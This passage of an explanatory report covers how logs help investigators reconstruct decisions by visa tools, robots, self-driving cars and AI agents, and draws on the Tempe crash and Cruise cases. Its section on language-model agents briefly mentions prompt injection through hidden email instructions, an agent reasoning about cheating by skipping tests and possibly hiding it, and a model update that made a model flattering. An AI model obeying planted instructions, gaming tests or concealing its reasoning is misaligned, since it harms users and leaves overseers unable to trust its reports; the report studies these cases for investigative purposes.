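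This reasoning suits the court's task, but a judge who compares the stated reasons with the evidence can tell only whether they are plausible, not whether they are faithful to how the officer decided. Suppose a risk indicator persuades an officer to refuse a student, and the officer then writes that the student has too little money. If the bank statements support that, the refusal looks reasonable, and the only trace of the indicator's influence was in the spreadsheet.

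Later applicants have struggled to prove such an influence. One claimed that the officer's notes showed a newer version, Chinook 3+, making the decision before the officer had opened the file. The Federal Court replied that the significance of this was "far from clear and invites speculation". In *Ana Karen Juarez Lopez v The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*, Justice Grammond found too little evidence that Chinook 3+ had unduly influenced the officer, or that the officer had not really made the decision. Judges presume that an officer considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise, which is difficult when the department has discarded the records most likely to show it.

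Applicants can still win without those records if the stated reasons are poor. The International Bar Association describes a harder case for the government, *Safarian*, in which the officer's notes were largely boilerplate. *Federal Court remits case* (Carolino, 2026) describes another, in which the court refused to let the minister's lawyers fill obvious gaps in an officer's reasoning about a woman from Nepal who wanted to study in Montreal. Officers therefore have to write adequate reasons when they make the decision, whichever software they use.

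Patterns are also hard to find by reviewing individual cases. If an indicator made officers slightly more suspicious of one group of applicants, each refusal might be reasonable by itself. The refusal rate for study permits rose from 31% in 2016 to 34% in 2018, according to court documents cited by The Logic, but two percentage points of that increase came before Chinook existed, and changes in who applied could also have raised the rate. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare similar applications with and without an indicator, which requires a record of which applications had one.

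### Why officers seldom learn that they were wrong

Even an officer who reads every explanation carefully has little chance to learn which ones to trust. This matters because, in the studies Berger and colleagues compared, people who saw explanations but never learned the outcome did particularly badly.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 travellers carry forged documents. A tool refers 200 people to officers, who examine them thoroughly and find that 50 have forged documents and 150 are false alarms. The other 50 forgers pass through unreported. Officers can see that a quarter of the tool's referrals are correct, but they can't tell from their own work that it misses half the forgeries. The agency could examine some of the travellers it would otherwise have cleared, but only about one in 200 of them has a forged document, so it would have to check 500 to find two or three.

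Refusals are even harder to assess. An officer who refuses a student because she might not leave at the end of her course can never find out whether she would have left. If the student wins in court, the officer learns only that the reasons given for the refusal were inadequate.

Airport security uses a partial remedy in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately shows the screener whether she noticed them. An immigration department could similarly add old cases with known errors to a reviewer's list, as long as it removed those cases before anyone acted on them.

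Officers sometimes find an error in a record and cannot get it corrected. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office launched Helios, a service through which border officers search watchlists held in separate systems. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that a dedicated team had previously corrected errors in real time. With Helios, only the owner of the original record could correct it, and officers had no proper way to report a mistake. The Home Office told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records.

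The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting form more than a year later, on 25 October 2025. The form asks for reference numbers to identify each case, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*. By March 2026 staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Before the form was introduced, an officer who stopped a traveller because of a wrong record could truthfully explain the stop, but her explanation rested on false information that she had no power to correct.

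### Secrecy and its price

Authorities often withhold explanations on purpose. In the dispute over IPIC, the Home Office argued that people who knew how it prioritised cases could make sure theirs came last. It also argued that the documents might reveal unannounced enforcement operations, and that details of what officials consider, such as the barriers to acting against someone, could help people evade control. The US Department of Homeland Security likewise exempts the risk assessments in its traveller-screening system from people's right to see their records. The EU's AI Act also has special rules for migration and border control.

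The person who had requested the documents replied that knowing what a tool recommends does not reveal how it reaches that recommendation. Migrants would need to know how much weight each factor carried, and be able to change those factors, to exploit the tool. Privacy International makes a similar argument, and objects that talk of "gaming" implies that migrants in general are cheats.

The ICO read all the withheld material and sided with the Home Office, which had to show only that disclosure "would be likely" to harm immigration control, not that it would. The ICO could not publish the examples that helped persuade it, so outsiders cannot judge them.

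The critics' reply is convincing about the types of action that IPIC recommends, because a person who learns that the tool proposes people for removal still does not know how to avoid being selected. The reply is less convincing about the conditions in the rules, at least where people can change their circumstances to meet them. Nobody can change their date of birth, but if a pending legal claim lowered someone's priority, some people might lodge one for that purpose. The Home Office could assess each condition separately and withhold only those that people could exploit.

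These arguments concern disclosure to the public. They are not reasons to hide the basis of a recommendation from the official who reviews it, since she can already open the whole file. They also leave room for confidential disclosure to an auditor or a court. British courts hear secret evidence in some immigration cases, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the interests of the person who is not allowed to see it.

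Secrecy also removes one of the few ways an authority can learn of its mistakes. The ICO pointed out that people can ask the Home Office for the data it holds about them, but someone who has never heard of IPIC has little reason to ask. No traveller complained about the errors in Helios. Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border* reports the regulator's suggestion that this may be because the Home Office never told travellers why officers had stopped them. Telling a traveller at the desk that she is on a watchlist could alert a genuine suspect, but telling her afterwards, once the Home Office has established that the record was wrong, is much less risky.

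## What must a log contain for an investigator to reconstruct a decision?

A good decision log would have preserved what Canadian visa officers saw in their Chinook spreadsheets, which were discarded. Aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry an equivalent device that would continuously record sensor data and the relevant parts of the system's internal state.

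*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* claims that the record would let an investigator discover exactly why a robot made a wrong decision. That is credible for a robot with readable rules, but an investigator who has a neural network's entire internal state may still not know why the network mistook one object for another.

### The ethical black box

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The recorder holds one record about the robot, including its maker and the person responsible for it, and one about the log, including the times of its oldest and newest entries. The rest are operational records, which can contain sensor readings, movements, pictures, commands and decisions.

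By default, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. It stores user commands as they arrive. Once the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest.

In one example from the draft, a small wheeled robot turns left and records the reason "obstacle detected". Two of its eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15, while the others read 0.05, so an investigator can check the reason against these readings. The draft also has separate fields for the movement the software ordered and the movement that took place. If a robot hits someone after its software ordered a stop, the investigator can see from these fields that the brakes or motors need checking.

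Almost all of this is optional. Every record must contain its size, date, time and a checksum, and an operational record must add only the time on the robot's own clock. A robot could therefore comply with the draft without recording any decisions. The table compares the draft with what an investigator needs.

| What to record | Field in the 2022 draft | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
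| Synchronised clocks | Recorder's time and robot's time (required) | Events on different machines appear in the wrong order |
| Software and model version | Robot's version number (optional) | Engineers test a program that was not running |
| Inputs | Sensor readings, sound and images (optional) | Nobody can tell whether the system misread the scene |
| Options considered | None | Nobody can tell whether the software overlooked a better action or rejected it |
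| Confidence | None | A near-guess looks the same as a clear case |
| Action taken | Ordered and actual movement (optional) | A mechanical fault looks like a bad decision |
| What the operator's screen showed | The robot's text replies (optional) | The operator takes the blame for missing a warning she never saw |
| What the operator did | Text commands (optional) | Her override looks like the system's own choice |

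Manufacturers can put the missing items in their own fields, but an investigator then needs each manufacturer's key to read them. The log also has only one record about the robot, so after an update it can give only one version number, even if the remaining entries come from two versions.

An error in the draft's sample log shows why accurate timestamps matter. A user's commands to halt and to run again are both timed at 08:40:27.1, although the second appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is presumably a copying error, and it can be detected because the records are in order. An investigator merging logs from two machines can't rely on that check, because the records from the two logs have no existing order relative to each other.

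Winfield and colleagues offer the list of fields as a first draft for comment. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues proposed experiments to find out what a recorder must log to be useful in an accident investigation. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues treat the recorder's data as one part of a wider investigation, so investigators would still need to interview witnesses even if the log were complete.

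### Other logging standards

The IEEE 7001 standard grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5, with separate scales for different groups, including accident investigators. A hospital could use it to tell suppliers how much their robots must record, but the standard does not define a file format.

An event data recorder in a road vehicle stores measurements such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a second kind of recorder that logs when the system was on, when it issued a request for the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. These entries can establish whether the driver or the software was in control, but not why the software steered as it did.

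ISO/IEC 24970 is a logging standard for AI systems of every kind. The 2025 draft requires a system to create log entries during routine operation, when automated monitoring detects something and when a person intervenes, according to *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, a German engineering association that sells advice on the subject. The contents list in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) names more specific triggers, such as extreme input values, inputs outside the system's domain and possible attacks.

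According to VDE, the information to log includes error codes, their severity, attempts to recover and any warning to the user. However, an error code exists only if the software detects the error. A sepsis program cannot detect that it has wrongly given a very sick patient a low score, so an investigator has to rely on the routine log entry. How much that entry contains depends largely on the manufacturer, because the VDE draft does not prescribe a fixed format. The draft can therefore fit almost any product, but investigators may find different contents in each product's log. The black-box draft has the opposite weakness, because it sets a strict format but requires manufacturers to record very little.

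ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging, was nearly finished in 2026. National bodies voted on ISO/IEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft, while DIN's *Artificial intelligence* already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but describes the German version as a final draft. A buyer whose supplier claims compliance should ask which version the supplier means.

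A companion European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Its special provisions for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database, cover the period of use, the database, the input data and the people who reviewed the result. At a border, such records could show who confirmed a match and against which list, but not, by themselves, why the software proposed it.

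### An invented log: a robot in the corridor

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying linen along a narrow hospital corridor at night when a resuscitation team comes up behind it with a trolley. The robot stops and blocks the way. One operator, at a desk elsewhere in the building, supervises all the robots. The software ranks the option with the lowest penalty score first. The log lines below, also invented, are the ones an investigator might pick out of a much larger file.

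| Time | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00.0 | Robot's clock 0.1 s behind hospital time; operator's console 0.2 s ahead | Are times from different machines comparable? |
| 02:00:00.1 | Planner 5.2.1; person detector 18; map of 3 March | Which software made the decision? |
| 02:14:06.3 | Message received: resuscitation team using corridor B | Did the robot receive the emergency call? |
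| 02:14:06.4 | Chosen: pull into bay (cost 12). Also considered: drive on to lobby (20), stop here (45) | What were the options? |
| 02:14:13.8 | Bed in bay (confidence 0.97). Person 3 m ahead (0.52, threshold 0.50). Camera images saved | What did the robot detect, and how confidently? |
| 02:14:13.9 | Bay ruled out: occupied. Lobby ruled out: person ahead. Chosen: stop here | Why did it stop? |
| 02:14:14.0 | Wheels ordered to stop; stationary at 02:14:14.6 | Did the machine do what the software ordered? |
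| 02:14:17.1 | Console displayed "Robot 4 waiting: person ahead" in grey, sixth of nine messages | What could the operator see? |
| 02:14:31.5 | Push from behind; brakes held | When did the robot obstruct the team? |
| 02:14:42.7 | Operator opened camera view; pressed "drive on" at 02:14:47.2 | What did the operator do? |
| 02:14:55.0 | Robot entered lobby | When was the corridor clear? |

The robot held the team up for about 24 seconds. It had received the emergency call and had a sensible plan, but someone had left a bed in the bay. It could still have used the lobby, but then its person detector reported someone ahead, with a confidence just above the threshold. The saved images show that the detector had mistaken a drip stand for a person. If the log had kept only the summary "person ahead", the investigator would have looked for someone who wasn't there.

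The message was grey, stood sixth in a list and did not mention the emergency. The operator opened the camera view almost 26 seconds after it appeared. Without a log entry showing what was on her screen, that delay would look like inattention. Only the console can record this entry, because the robot can log that it sent a message but not when or how the message appeared. The log cannot show whether she read it. Investigators would have to ask her, or she would have to wear eye-tracking glasses while working, like the doctors in the simulated ward.

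The clock check also protects her. She took about 33 seconds to send the robot on its way after it stopped. If the console's clock had been running 20 seconds fast and nobody knew, the merged log would have shown a delay of 53 seconds.

### Replaying a decision and describing it

Engineers can replay a decision if feeding the log into the same software gives the same result. For that, the log must contain the exact software versions and settings, every input the planner used, the contents of its memory at the start and any random numbers it drew. A log that only describes the decision might contain a single line, such as "stopped, person ahead". It is short and anyone can read it, but it doesn't let engineers test whether the stated reason is true.

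The engineers should first replay the corridor incident without changing anything. If the robot doesn't stop in the replay, the log lacks something that affected the decision, such as the order in which two programs finished their calculations. If it does stop, they can lower the confidence for the person from 0.52 to 0.45 and run the replay again, and the robot should drive on to the lobby. They can then restore that value and remove the bed, and the robot should pull into the bay. Either change would have kept the corridor clear, so the message on the operator's screen gave only one of two causes.

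Replay requires much more data than the black-box draft's default settings provide. A robot moving at one metre a second travels ten metres between camera images taken ten seconds apart. The robot in the corridor drove for only about seven seconds between the emergency call and the decision to stop, so the recorder might not have captured the drip stand.

The entry at 02:14:13.9 is a recorded cause, because the planner wrote it while ruling out each option. Suppose the hospital's reporting software later produces the sentence "Robot 4 stopped to let the resuscitation team pass." This explanation is plausible, but nothing in the log suggests that the robot had detected the team before they pushed it. Explanations written after the event belong in a separate file, with the time of writing, the author or program, and the log entries that support each statement. Otherwise, someone reading them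 a year later may mistake them for part of the original record.

A recorded cause can also be wrong. A programmer might make the robot log "obstacle detected" for every left turn, including those it makes for other reasons. The investigator still has to check the recorded cause against the sensor readings or replay the decision.

Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its recorder to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge that this would break the rule that data never flows from the recorder back to the robot. A separate computer could avoid this by answering from a copy of the log.

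### Storage, retention and privacy

A robot that saves 2 kB of internal state ten times a second produces about 1.7 GB a day. One camera recording at 5 Mbit/s adds 54 GB a day, about 30 times as much. A recorder with 64 GB of memory could hold 37 days of internal state alone, but only about 27 hours if it also stored the video.

If a robot goes back to work after an incident, a recorder that overwrites its oldest entries will erase the evidence. Staff need a quick way to lock the relevant part of the log, and one of them must be responsible for locking it.

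It may be better for a hospital to keep all of a robot's video for a few days, and the much smaller record of its internal state for months, than to keep video only around unusual events. Keeping only those events would save money. Ten minutes from one camera takes up 375 MB, so 20 events a day would need 7.5 GB, compared with 54 GB for the full day. But the video would be lost whenever the software failed to recognise an event as unusual. If a patient later complained that a robot had brushed against her, and the robot had registered no contact, there would be no video of it.

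How long to keep a log depends on when questions are likely to arise. Everyone in the corridor knew about the blocked trolley at once, but a refused visa applicant may take months to reach a court. The law sets minimum periods for some systems. VDE notes that under the draft ISO/IEC standard, organisations should keep logs long term only where regulation or the law requires it.

The same recordings show patients in hospital gowns, visitors and staff. Blurring their faces protects their privacy but also alters the images an investigator would use to check the person detector. Restricting access does less damage to the evidence. According to VDE's summary, outsiders may see logs only if they have permission and can store them securely and delete them afterwards.

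Operators also have an interest in privacy, because the log records the time of every click. If managers use the log to rank staff by speed, an operator may learn to acknowledge messages before reading them. Prompt responses in the log would then be weak evidence that she was paying attention.

### Detecting changes to a log

After a death, the hospital, the manufacturer and the operator may each have a reason to want a line changed. Chained hashes make such changes detectable. A cryptographic hash function *H* turns any text into a short code. Changing one character produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly write another text with the same one. The recorder calculates the code for each entry from the entry itself and the previous code:

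*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

If someone falsifies a log entry to show that the message on the operator's console was red and at the top of the list, the entry's code no longer matches. If they replace that code, the next entry's code no longer matches, and so on to the end of the file.

A forger who controls the whole file could recalculate every later code, or delete the last hour. The recorder can guard against this by regularly sending its latest code to an outside body, such as a regulator. A code from the widely used SHA-256 function is 32 bytes long, so sending one every minute adds less than 50 kB a day, and it reveals nothing about patients. If someone later alters an entry from before the last transmission, the chain will no longer match the regulator's copy.

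The black-box draft offers much weaker protection. Its checksum uses a non-cryptographic hash, which can reveal accidental damage, but a person who edits a record can easily compute a matching checksum. The draft also specifies a 64-bit hash but allows only eight hexadecimal characters to store it, which can hold only 32 bits.

Stronger designs have been proposed. The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes an open framework that combines hash chains with digital signatures and public registers, and its founder says it provides "mathematical proof". That proof would show only whether someone had altered the record. The Therac-25's display of 6 units was false from the start, and a hash chain would have preserved the false number. A hash chain also can't reveal an event that was never recorded. Recording a numbered entry every second, even when nothing happens, would at least show when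 the recorder was off.

Deleting private data from a chain would break the sequence. The usual solution is to store each image outside the chain and put only its hash inside, so that the hospital can delete the image and leave the chain intact. The hospital could also encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted, a method that the VeritasChain framework includes. Either way, the chain still proves that a recording existed, but nobody can view it.

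### Agents that use language models

Some autonomous systems are now language models that use software tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out tasks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the information an investigator needs to explain an incident with such an agent, much of which has no equivalent in a robot's recorder.

The log has to include the text the model received as well as the text it wrote. In one case that Ezell and colleagues cite, researchers extracted sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions for the agent. Suppose a hospital's booking agent cancels a patient's scan after reading a message of that kind. If the log shows only "scan cancelled", the agent will seem to have made an inexplicable mistake. With the message in the log, the investigator can find the instruction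 and the hospital can look for others like it.

A log must also record tool errors. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that normally looks up a person's past orders before giving advice. When the database rejects the request because of too much traffic, the agent gives generic advice instead. If the log left out the database error, the generic advice would look like poor reasoning.

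A layer of ordinary code, known as scaffolding, sits between the model and its tools. It assembles the model's input and passes on its requests, and it can lose information on the way. For example, a programming agent may fail to fix a fault because the scaffolding did not show it all the error messages. The log must therefore contain both the tool's full output and the part that reached the model, just as the robot's log must contain both the message the robot sent and what appeared on the operator's screen.

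An investigator also needs the developer's standing instructions to the model, called the system prompt, with the date of every change. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because its system prompt had been changed. An investigator who had only the users' questions could not have found that cause.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to it. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But developers can spoil this evidence by penalising a model for reasoning about cheating, which in the same research could lead it to hide the behaviour. Written reasoning can also omit what mattered, as in the experiment with hints, so the log should not label it as a recorded cause.

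Replaying an agent's decision is harder than replaying the robot's. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so one repetition proves little, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model before anyone investigates. If it is still available, engineers can run the same case many times. Suppose the booking agent cancels the scan in 30 of 100 runs with the suspicious email and in none of 100 without it. The email is then almost certainly a cause, even though the agent didn't cancel the scan in most of the runs that included it. For this test, the hospital needs the exact model version, its settings and the full text of every input, and its contract must require the supplier to keep that version available.

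## Have logs shown what went wrong, and did people learn from them?

Investigators have used logs to work out what an autonomous system did, sometimes to a fraction of a second, but they have usually needed other evidence to explain why nobody stopped it. The most detailed example here is a road crash, because few if any incidents in hospitals, at fires or at borders have had such a thorough public investigation.

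### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes to prevent others and does not assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline based on the car's log.

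The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object, then predicted its path from its past positions and from what such objects usually do. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the past positions and started the prediction again.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Response |
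|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
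| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The woman was crossing the road throughout. Her successive positions would have shown this, but the software kept discarding them. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

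The software delayed braking for a second because Uber feared false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually.

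The logged speeds suggest that the delay in braking mattered less than the much longer time lost in the four seconds before it, when the software was tracking the woman without recognising that she was crossing. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². Police tests showed that the car could manage about 9 on that road, but Uber had limited the software to 7 and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation with both limits suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, instead of 39, if it had started braking at once.

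### What the log could not show

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB needed several kinds of evidence to work out what she had been doing and whether she could have prevented the crash.

| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Driving software's log |
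| The software held back from braking for a second | The log and Uber's account of the design |
| The operator was looking down | Camera facing the driver's seat |
| She was not using the car's tablet | Tablet's log |
| Her phone was streaming a television show | Streaming companies' records |
| An attentive driver could have reacted in time | Observations at the scene and braking tests |
| Uber rarely checked on its operators | Interviews and company records |

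The operator told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet that operators used to report unusual events. The tablet's log did not match her account, but it did not show what she was looking at instead, and her phone was out of the camera's view. The streaming records provided the missing information. A hospital investigating a missed alarm might similarly need records from a pager or a second screen that the robot's supplier has never seen.

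The video from the front of the car made the road look darker than it was, which could have misled the investigators. The woman becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, so the crash looks almost unavoidable. Four nights later, a police officer of similar height stood at the scene in dark clothes with a bicycle, and another officer, driving the same car slowly, could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

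The investigators could also check part of Uber's log against Volvo's own recorders, which had stored the car's movements and agreed with Uber's data. Volvo's recorders did not store how Uber's software classified the woman, so for that the NTSB depended on data and a playback that Uber supplied. Because of a communication delay, nobody could tell whether the car had started to slow down before the operator took the wheel.

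Uber also had recordings that might have helped it prevent the crash. The operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road during her first lap of the route, about 23 minutes earlier. The company could review such videos, but supervisors said they seldom did. They caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones in the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018.

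### Hospital devices

A device's settings can show what it did without explaining why staff chose them. In 2006, a cancer patient in Edmonton, Canada, received four days' worth of chemotherapy in four hours and later died. A nurse had programmed the infusion pump to deliver 28.8 ml an hour, the amount for a whole day. The correct rate was 1.2 ml an hour, so the pump ran 24 times too fast, which accounts for the four hours. But a second nurse had checked the calculation and also reached 28.8. To find out how two people could make the same mistake, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada had to examine how staff calculated the rate and what information was on the drug's label.

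Error messages did even less to settle a dispute over a surgical robot in Pennsylvania. During a prostate operation at Bryn Mawr Hospital, a da Vinci robot displayed errors, the team could not get it working again, and the surgeon finished with other instruments. The patient, Roland Mracek, sued the manufacturer over his injuries. He lost in 2009 and again on appeal in 2010, because he had no expert evidence that the robot was defective or that a defect had injured him. The messages showed that the robot had stopped working, but not why it had stopped or what harm that had done.

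Neither machine had much autonomy. If a pump adjusted its own rate, investigators would also have to find out why the software set each rate, which they could not learn from the settings the nurse entered.

### When the company holds the record

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had video of all this, so the argument that followed was mainly about what the company had shown, and to whom.

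California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October. The department said Cruise had shown it only part of the accident and had not disclosed the dragging, according to Luu, who published a condensed version of the inquiry report Cruise later released. Cruise says its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the briefings the day after the accident.

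The law firm still criticised the company severely. It found that connection problems sometimes stopped the video from playing, and that Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud because they preferred to let the "video speak for itself" (Fortune, 2024). Cruise also gave the media an incomplete video. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's.

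Smart Cities Dive reports that the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations in addition to the company's own inquiry. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving the federal road-safety regulator a false written report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Giving a regulator the video file is therefore much better than showing the video in a meeting. With its own copy, the regulator can rewatch the recording, check whether anything is missing and ask its own experts to examine it. The recording should come with a short written account of the main events, because a viewer who expects one collision can easily miss what happens after it.

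Similar problems affect incidents with AI agents. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning. In 2026, outside reviewers with access to agents' transcripts reconstructed an incident in considerable detail. But even a company with full access to its own records may be unsure of the cause. After an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem.

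### Investigating a staged accident

The organisers of a staged accident know what they arranged, so they can check whether investigators reached the right answer, which nobody can know for certain after a real accident. *RoboTIPS*, the British research programme behind much of the work on the ethical black box, set out to stage several accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes plans for accidents involving a robot that helps people at home, a toy or educational robot, and a self-driving vehicle.

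*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes another in the series. Volunteers acted out a story in a mock warehouse in Bristol. "Paul" wore a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. He scuffled with a colleague, "Mike", who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went back to work without a supervisor, and a box fell on his face. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone, and then read the log, which held 12 measurements for each second.

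The investigators were confident in their explanation of the second accident. Every measurement had dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the frame had lost power and locked his arms. The organisers had cut the power, although for safety they did so when he was not moving a box. The investigators could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested he had not, but the sensors that detect muscle activity had failed to record that day, a fault nobody had planned.

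The investigators, neither of whom was an expert on such devices, had trouble reading the data. They wanted software that could plot the measurements over time or play them back. Someone still has to interpret what the recorder stores, as The Next Web's *How to investigate when a robot causes an accident* (2022) acknowledges. The zeros could also have come from a fault in the recorder, and the investigators suggested a regular "powered up and working" entry so that such a fault could be recognised.

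Afterwards, they also thought they should have read the log before the interviews, because they would have asked better questions. But they warned that a log is persuasive and incomplete, so an investigator who starts with it may stop looking for other explanations. One way to avoid this is to take each witness's first account before anyone reads the log, then return with specific questions.

This was one staged accident with two investigators, and everyone had the log. To measure how much the log helped, the researchers would have to give the same accident to several teams, some with the log and some without, and compare their answers with what happened.

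### Do people perform better after a review?

An after-action review, or debrief, is a meeting in which people discuss a recent event, work out why it happened as it did and decide what to change. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 31 studies, with 46 samples and 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. The results were similar for teams and individuals, in simulated and real settings, and in medicine and other fields. Muñoz (2022) reports that a later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur found a larger effect of 0.79.

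Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as an improvement of about 25%, a figure others often repeat. It probably comes from the effect size of 0.67 standard deviations, which would move an average performer from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. The figure doesn't mean 25% fewer mistakes. If teams scored 60 points on average, with a standard deviation of ten, a debrief would add 6.7 points, or about 11%.

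Some of the improvement may also have other causes. The analysis included studies that compared the same people before and after a debrief, and they might have improved with practice anyway. It also counted people's ratings of their own performance. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the overall quality of this evidence as modest, because the studies varied in quality and their results differed widely.

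Anyone who wants to copy the result needs to know what counted as a debrief. Participants had to work things out for themselves, discuss specific events, and use more than one source of information. The purpose had to be learning, without punishment. A manager reading a robot's log aloud and telling staff what they did wrong would not count. Uber's checks of its operators' videos would not count either, since half of the 18 operators it caught lost their jobs.

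It is less clear that recordings make debriefs better. Hirsch reports in *Debriefs increase team performance by 20%* that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no clear evidence that multimedia aids such as video helped. Villado and Arthur tested this in 2013 with 47 teams of four on a complex task. Teams that held reviews performed better than teams that did not, but those that watched a recording did no better than those that relied on memory. Keiser examined 113 reviews in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* and found that researchers used technology in the task itself in 92% of them, but in the feedback in only 52%.

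These results may not apply to work with autonomous systems. Team members can remember much of what they and their colleagues did, but nobody in Tempe could have remembered that the software had classified a woman as a vehicle, because only the log recorded it.

A hospital study suggests that device records might help when memory is unreliable. Edelson and colleagues (2008) held weekly debriefs at a Chicago hospital, using defibrillator recordings of how staff had performed chest compressions and ventilation. Afterwards, compressions were deeper and the share of patients whose hearts started beating again rose from 45% to 59%, but the share who survived to leave hospital did not improve. The researchers compared results with an earlier period and did not assign patients at random, so other changes may have contributed. The recordings also covered the staff's technique, not decisions made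 by the machine.

After-Action Review for AI, a method that Jonathan Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University helped develop, applies the same idea to a machine's decisions. People watch an AI system play a strategy game and, at set points, write down what they expected, what happened and why. In an experiment by Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), people who knew such games and used this procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault in the AI as those who used no set procedure, and they located the faults more precisely. This is good evidence that a structured review helps people find a system's weaknesses, but it does not show that they would then supervise the system better, or that they could do the same under the pressure of a fire.

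### Recorders in the operating room

Some hospitals record whole operations, including video, sound and the patient's vital signs. Jung and colleagues (2020) analysed the first year of recordings from the OR Black Box, one of these systems, at a hospital in Toronto. In 132 keyhole operations, they counted a median of 20 errors and eight resulting events, such as bleeding, per operation. Most of these would never have reached an incident report, so teams can learn much more from recordings than from these reports. But the study did not test whether reviewing the recordings reduced errors.

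A small randomised trial in Toronto came closer to testing this (Bonrath and colleagues, 2015). Trainee surgeons who were coached using videos of their own operations later made fewer technical errors than those with ordinary training. The coaching also included feedback and demonstrations, so the trial cannot show how much the recordings contributed. The trainees were learning to operate by hand, and nobody has shown that the same approach would help surgeons notice a robot's mistakes.

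### Repairing the system

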